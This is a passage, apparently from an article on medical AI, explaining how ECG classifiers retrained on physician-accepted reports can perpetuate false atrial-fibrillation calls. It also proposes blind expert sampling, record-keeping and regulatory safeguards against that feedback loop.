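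A classifier retrained on physician-checked reports can repeat an earlier classifier's error if physicians accept it often enough. Suppose the current classifier calls AF on every ECG that shows frequent premature beats but no AF. A new classifier trained only on the checked reports, with a threshold of 0.5, repeats the error if physicians accepted more than half of these calls.

The Swedish doctors accepted 47% of the false calls, which is just below that line. But developers usually add new reports to the old training set instead of replacing it. Suppose the old set has 1,000 of these ECGs, 60% of them labeled AF, and each round of retraining adds 1,000 more at the Swedish rate:

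| Rounds of retraining | Share labeled AF | Does the classifier still call AF? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | Yes |
| 1 | 53.5% | Yes |
| 2 | 51.3% | Yes |
| 3 | 50.3% | Yes |
| 4 | 49.6% | No |

The false calls continued through three rounds, although physicians rejected most of them each time. Even with an average acceptance rate of 47%, there may still be one kind of tracing on which nearly every physician accepts the error. For those tracings, each round would add more wrong labels and make the classifier more confident.

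Missed AF can return in the same way, for example when physicians accept "sinus tachycardia" as the reading of very fast AF.

The problem is worst for ECGs that the machine releases as normal without review, because using those readings as labels means training the classifier on its own uncorrected output. Leaving these ECGs out would give the new training set too few ordinary normal ECGs. A service could instead have cardiologists read a random 5% of the released ECGs without seeing the machine's reading, and give each of these more weight in training. In the earlier example, that would be about 125 ECGs a day, or five hours of reading.

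A hospital can trace such errors later only if it stores the machine's suggestion, whether the physician saw it before giving a reading, and the physician's first and final readings. The description of CODE-II lists the cardiologist's identity, the date and whether a report is original or revised, but no field for a machine's suggestion.

Regulators have anticipated part of the problem. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires makers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The FDA can authorize a plan for future changes, including retraining, and the tests each new version must pass.

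Tests that compare a new version of the software with the old one need labels from experts who read a random sample of ECGs without seeing either version's output. A test against physician-checked reports would favor a version that has learned the errors physicians accepted.
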